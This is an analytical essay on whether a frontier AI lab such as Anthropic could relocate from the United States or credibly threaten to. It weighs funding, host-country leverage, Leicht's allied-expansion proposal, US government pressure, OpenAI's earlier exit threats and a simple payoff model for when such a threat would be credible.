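A common objection to relocation is that no country is both rich enough to host a frontier lab and independent enough to protect it. On this view, only the United States, China and the European Union are real centres of power, and a lab that moved to a smaller country would remain within reach of one of them, usually the one it had left.

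Other countries have the money, so the first half of the claim is too strong if it means that they lack it. Replacing Anthropic's 5 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion, which is about 6 per cent of Britain's annual economic output, 7 per cent of France's, 10 per cent of Canada's and 1 per cent of the whole EU's. Private investors would pay for much of it, and the spending would be spread over several years. The difficulty is finding someone who can commit that much. The EU is rich enough, but the cost is roughly equal to its entire annual budget, most of which goes to farmers and poorer regions. Abu Dhabi could commit the money very quickly, but it is the host least able to defy the US government.

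In August 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. He lives and works in Europe, yet he lost access to American online services and payment cards, and some European banks became reluctant to deal with him. The EU didn't protect him with the law it had used against US sanctions on Iran in 2018. If Europe couldn't protect one judge's access to ordinary banking, a lab's founders would have reason to doubt that it could keep thousands of employees paid.

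Europe has also resisted American pressure successfully. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his demand for Greenland. The EU prepared to retaliate against €93 billion of American goods, and he withdrew the threat within days. The planned retaliation may not have been decisive, since financial markets had fallen and there were other factors. But Europe saw Greenland as a question of territory and was willing to risk a trade war over it. A lab's safety would depend on whether European governments cared about it as much as they did about Greenland, or only as much as they did about one judge.

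The best reply to the objection is that hosting a lab would make a country more powerful. A medium-sized state with little leverage over the United States today might have a great deal if the world's best model ran on its soil. Leicht makes a version of this argument about data centres, saying that a country able to switch off 10 per cent of the computing power used to run models could raise prices everywhere. He compares this to OPEC's oil exporters, many of which gained influence from a single-digit share of world supply. A host could also hold a lab to its contracts by threatening to shut down the lab's machines.

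A large share of the world's AI computing power would probably be expensive to acquire and more expensive to keep. Ten per cent of the present total is about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which would need about 1.4 gigawatts at recent sites. France could plausibly supply that much power. But if world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a country would need eleven times as much computing power to have the same share two years later, and most of the new chips would be American designs.

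The host would gain bargaining power only once the data centre was running, and only if the lab was still at the frontier by then. For about two years before that, the host would be in a dispute with Washington while the data centre was still being built. Bringing a model already powerful enough to change the balance between countries wouldn't solve this, because the US government could copy the model or seize the servers before they left. The argument that a lab would give its host bargaining power therefore works best for a lab that moves early, while its models are valuable but not yet decisive, and makes its most important advances in the new country.

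The Netherlands and Taiwan both host indispensable companies, with mixed results. The Dutch company ASML has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, but since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has refused to let it sell them to China. Taiwan's chip factories give the United States a strong reason to defend the island, but also a reason to want factories at home, and TSMC has promised to invest $165 billion in Arizona. In both cases the company gave its home country influence in Washington, but also made the US government more determined to control what the company did.

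A frontier lab would probably have the same effect on its host. European governments acting together might be able to withstand the pressure, since they have ASML, a large market and, in France, the electricity. But they would have to agree to do so for a company that would build its data centres and pay most of its taxes in only one or two of their countries.

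## Would a gradual move or a threat to leave work better?

A lab that can't move everything at once might still move part of its operations. Leicht, for example, proposes putting a sizeable minority of American labs' compute and business in allied democracies. He would be as happy for OpenAI or Google DeepMind to do this as Anthropic. The lab would remain an American company, but it would have somewhere else to work and perhaps a stronger position in a dispute with Washington.

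### Leicht's plan

Leicht wants a group of allied countries to work out what they could offer together, then ask the labs what they would need to expand there. He would start with Canada and Europe, with Britain in a leading role. He thinks the EU lacks the money, talent and infrastructure to do it alone, and that some of America's closest security partners might not risk a step that Washington could see as hostile.

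Government contracts are the quickest thing to offer, because a ministry can sign a long contract to use Claude in public administration or national security without waiting for new power stations. These contracts would replace some of what Anthropic lost when the Pentagon broke with it. Countries that make chip equipment or advanced machinery could also give cooperating labs preferential access to it.

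Funding is a harder problem. Venture capital investment in 2025 came to $340 billion in the United States and $58 billion in Europe, according to Crunchbase figures cited in a reader's comment on Redwood Research's essay. Leicht hopes pension and sovereign wealth funds would fill some of the gap. He also thinks governments should offer competitive corporate tax rates, issue permits quickly and let labs build their own gas turbines or small nuclear reactors. But he doesn't think governments should build the data centres themselves, because they might end up without a customer.

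The allies would also have to share the proceeds. If they all paid for a data centre in France, France would get the tax revenue and could switch the machines off. Leicht suggests that the allies share the investment costs and the tax revenue, though he admits that this wouldn't be easy to arrange.

The host would mainly gain more reliable access to American models, since it could shut down the machines of a lab that broke its contract. The host would also collect some corporate tax, which Leicht thinks could matter a great deal if AI replaces many workers and income tax revenue falls. He concedes that the sums might be modest at first because the host would have to offer tax breaks to compete with America's low rates.

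The lab would get more computing power, new customers and a second government with an interest in its survival, but that government would also gain power over the lab. Leicht answers that some government can switch off a data centre wherever it is, so a lab has to decide whether to leave everything with the government that has just threatened it.

### Quiet expansion and public offers

The plan depends on Washington not seeing it as an attempt to take American companies away. Leicht would present it as buying American, since allies would be investing in American firms and building those firms' products into their own industries.

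This is hard to reconcile with part of his case, because he lists "a credible threat if the U.S. overreaches" among the benefits of building up the allies. American officials can also read his essay, and they have a reason to object to a foreign base that gives a lab some protection from them.

Leicht opposes public offers to "poach" a lab because they draw attention to this conflict. An open letter would force the lab to refuse before anyone could discuss a smaller version.

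Austria's letter to the EU in June was an offer of this kind. Stanciuc notes that it didn't specify whether Austria meant a subsidiary, an equity stake, local data storage or something looser. Two weeks later, Anthropic publicly committed itself to Washington, much as Leicht had predicted. The backlash he feared didn't come, but the administration had little to punish, because the offer was vague and Anthropic showed no interest in it.

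Anthropic has been expanding abroad without any such campaign. Reuters' *Anthropic to boost hiring in Europe after opening Milan office* (2026) reports that the company opened its sixth European office in May and planned to triple its international workforce. The company attributed the expansion to growing demand for Claude outside the United States.

### Would Washington allow a slow departure?

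Redwood Research expects a substantial backlash from the government even if a lab moved its employees and data centres a few at a time. As evidence of political will, it points to the Biden-era rule that would have made some companies keep half their computing power at home.

At a White House news conference on 20 November 2026, President Trump said he would put a "tremendous tax" on American companies that built data centres in other countries, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). He said China would otherwise take all of them, and that his administration wouldn't allow a proposed data centre in Finland. Ordinary commercial expansion, which Leicht hoped to present as good for America, was enough to prompt the threat, even without a company wanting to leave.

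It is unclear how seriously to take Trump's remarks. He gave no rate or date, and he said he hadn't yet told his own officials. He also contradicted himself, first saying that companies wouldn't be allowed to build abroad, then that they could as long as they paid. His administration's new chip rule, which exempts American companies building in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, had taken effect only a day earlier.

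A president can't create a tax without Congress, and after February's tariff ruling he can't use emergency powers instead. But Trump could get much the same result through export controls, for example by having the Commerce Department withdraw that exemption and add Finland to the list of countries that need a licence.

American politics may also push labs abroad. Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that communities across the country have turned against data centres, and that this anger helped elect many Democrats who promised restrictions. Trump wants those communities to accept data centres and demand payment in return. If they refuse, labs will have stronger commercial reasons to build in places like Finland, which will mean more of the foreign projects that Trump objects to.

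Moving staff abroad attracts less attention than putting up buildings there. A commenter on Redwood Research's essay thought politicians would find it easier to act against a mass exodus than against the trickle of researchers who join companies such as Mistral. A lab could therefore move much of its staff and many of its offices gradually, but it would need data centres to be independent, and Trump threatened to penalise those.

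### What a foreign site protects against

The June export directive showed that a foreign site gives little protection against an order to its American parent. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) quotes the order as covering foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", so Anthropic's British employees in London lost access to Fable and Mythos, as did its customers. Running the models from a data centre in Norway wouldn't have helped, because the order also restricted copies already abroad.

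The Norwegian government might have ordered the site to keep running. Anthropic's managers would then have had to break either Norwegian or American law. Most of them live in America, so they would probably have obeyed Washington, though the conflict might have brought Norway into the negotiations sooner.

A foreign office is more useful if the government acts against a lab's staff. Anthropic warned of targeted visa action in its prospectus, and Rahman reports that the government approved 219 people to work for the company on H-1B visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That equals about 4 per cent of its present workforce, though some of them may have left and other employees hold different visas. Staff who lost the right to stay in America could carry on working in London.

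A data centre abroad also protects a lab from problems with a particular American site, such as a county that refuses planning permission or a grid that can't supply enough power. If an outside company operates the foreign data centre, the lab has a spare supplier in case an American cloud company closes the lab's account.

American officials can't seize servers in Norway, but they may not need to. If the US government nationalised the parent company, it would own the parent's shares in the Norwegian subsidiary and could appoint new managers there.

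The French bank Paribas kept its Swiss subsidiary out of state control in 1981, when President François Mitterrand's government was preparing to nationalise the bank. Before the takeover, a friendly Swiss holding company called Pargesa gained control of the subsidiary. Paribas's chairman, Pierre Moussa, resigned in the scandal. Prosecutors later charged him with currency offences, but a court acquitted him. A lab could try something similar only if it already had a valuable subsidiary abroad and friendly investors ready to take control of it. Even then, a US president could use emergency powers to block the sale, since the buyer would be foreign.

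### What happened when OpenAI talked about leaving

On 24 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that his main objection was to a draft that might have classed ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", which would have brought extra safety requirements. Altman said OpenAI would try to comply, but that there were technical limits to what was possible.

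He withdrew the threat two days later, writing that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. Kim van Sparrentak, who worked on the law in the European Parliament, said lawmakers wouldn't let American companies blackmail them. In The Decoder's view (2023), OpenAI had never meant to leave a market of more than 500 million people to Google.

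The final Act, adopted in 2024, gave OpenAI part of what it wanted. It didn't automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk, but it did impose separate duties on their developers. The threat may have had little to do with this, because OpenAI had already been arguing that its general-purpose systems weren't inherently high-risk, and several European governments also wanted lighter rules.

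OpenAI's next dispute was with California, its home state. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving if state officials obstructed its restructuring, on which $19 billion of funding depended. A spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. The dispute ended the following month, when OpenAI made a qualified promise to keep its headquarters in California. The California Attorney General's memorandum says OpenAI can now expand in the state "as a result of this agreement", which suggests that staying was part of the bargain. OpenAI also accepted conditions on safety and on the non-profit's control.

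Neither case is much of a guide to leaving the United States. OpenAI could have left the European market just by ending service to customers there. It would have lost revenue but kept its chips, weights and researchers, and the EU would have had no way to make it stay. Moving from California to Texas would have been more disruptive for staff, but the company could have kept its data centres and American investors, and it wouldn't have needed an export licence. Although OpenAI had strong reasons to stay in both disputes, it was able to leave, which might not be true of a lab in serious conflict with Washington, even one with good reasons to go.

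No frontier lab is known to have threatened to leave the United States, though labs may have said more in private. Anthropic complied with the June directive, called it a misunderstanding and apologised to customers. The public calls to leave came from outsiders. Thomas Knapp, a libertarian columnist at The Garrison Center, urged labs to find a government that would promise not to interfere in return for investment and a reasonable amount of tax.

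### When would a threat be credible?

A threat to leave is credible only if the lab would be better off carrying it out than accepting the government's terms. Some invented numbers help to show how demanding this is. Suppose the lab's leaders value accepting the terms at 60 out of 100, a successful exit at 70, and a failed exit, which leaves the lab without chips or American customers, at 20. If the chance of success is *p*, leaving is worth:

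70*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 50*p*

This is more than 60 only when *p*, the chance of success, is above 0.8. The threshold is high because, compared with accepting the terms, the lab would gain 10 points if it succeeded and lose 40 if it failed.

Earlier investment abroad changes the values, because a lab with a working foreign data centre would have a fallback if its exit failed and a better starting position if it succeeded. The table also shows the effect of harsher government terms.

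| Situation | Accept terms | Successful exit | Failed exit | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing abroad | 60 | 70 | 20 | Over 80% |
| One foreign data centre | 60 | 75 | 40 | Over 57% |
| Nothing abroad, harsher terms | 45 | 70 | 20 | Over 50% |
| One foreign data centre, harsher terms | 45 | 75 | 40 | Over 14% |

Harsh terms make leaving much more attractive. A lab facing seizure might reasonably try to leave even if it would probably fail, but an annoying reporting rule would not justify the attempt. The decision also depends on leaders' principles. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February despite explicit threats, so its leaders may find some demands less acceptable than an outsider would expect.

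Even a credible threat might not gain the lab much. If the lab had a 90 per cent chance of success and nothing abroad, it would expect a payoff of 65 from leaving, so the government could keep it by improving the terms from 60 to 65.

The government can also lower the lab's chance of success. California had no obvious way to stop OpenAI's engineers from moving to Texas, but a threat to leave the country would give Washington time to tell chipmakers not to supply the lab abroad. If that cut the chance of success from 90 to 10 per cent, leaving would be worth only 25, and the lab would have to accept almost any terms. This is the strongest reason to agree with Redwood Research that labs can't use relocation as a bargaining chip.

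### Preparing without provoking a block

A lab could try to improve its odds by building a large data centre abroad before making any threat, but the government would have about two years to watch the construction. Officials would also have good reason to act early, when the site has no chips and the host country has little to lose. Once the site is running, the lab depends less on America and the host has jobs, tax revenue and computing power to defend.

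The same invented numbers illustrate the risk. If the finished site gave the lab an 80 per cent chance of a successful exit, leaving would be worth 68 with the values in the table's second row, compared with 60 for accepting the terms. But if the government noticed the plan and blocked it during construction, the lab would lose money and face worse treatment, leaving it with 50. Preparing would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a block was below about 44 per cent. If the chance of a successful exit was 60 per cent instead, leaving would be worth 61, only 1 more than accepting the terms, and even a 10 per cent risk of a block would be too high to justify preparing.

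A lab can accept a higher risk of a block if the site also makes money as an ordinary data centre. If that business added 5 points to the value of finishing the site, the lab with an 80 per cent chance could accept a risk of up to about 57 per cent. This favours Leicht's approach, in which a lab builds abroad because it needs power and customers there, and any later independence is a side benefit. The lab also wouldn't have to hide the site or lie about its purpose.

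Trump's remarks in November make that approach riskier, since he threatened to penalise foreign data centres whatever their purpose. A one-gigawatt site costs about $46 billion, so a 10 per cent tax would add $4.6 billion. Even without a tax, lenders may charge more for a project the president has said he wants to stop.

The remarks also suggest a smaller threat that labs could actually carry out, which is to build their next data centre in another country. A lab could do this without moving its headquarters or breaking existing contracts, and Trump clearly cares where data centres are built. The threat might win the lab faster permits or help with electricity at home. But it would work only for capacity the lab hasn't yet committed to an American site, and only while American companies can still send chips abroad.
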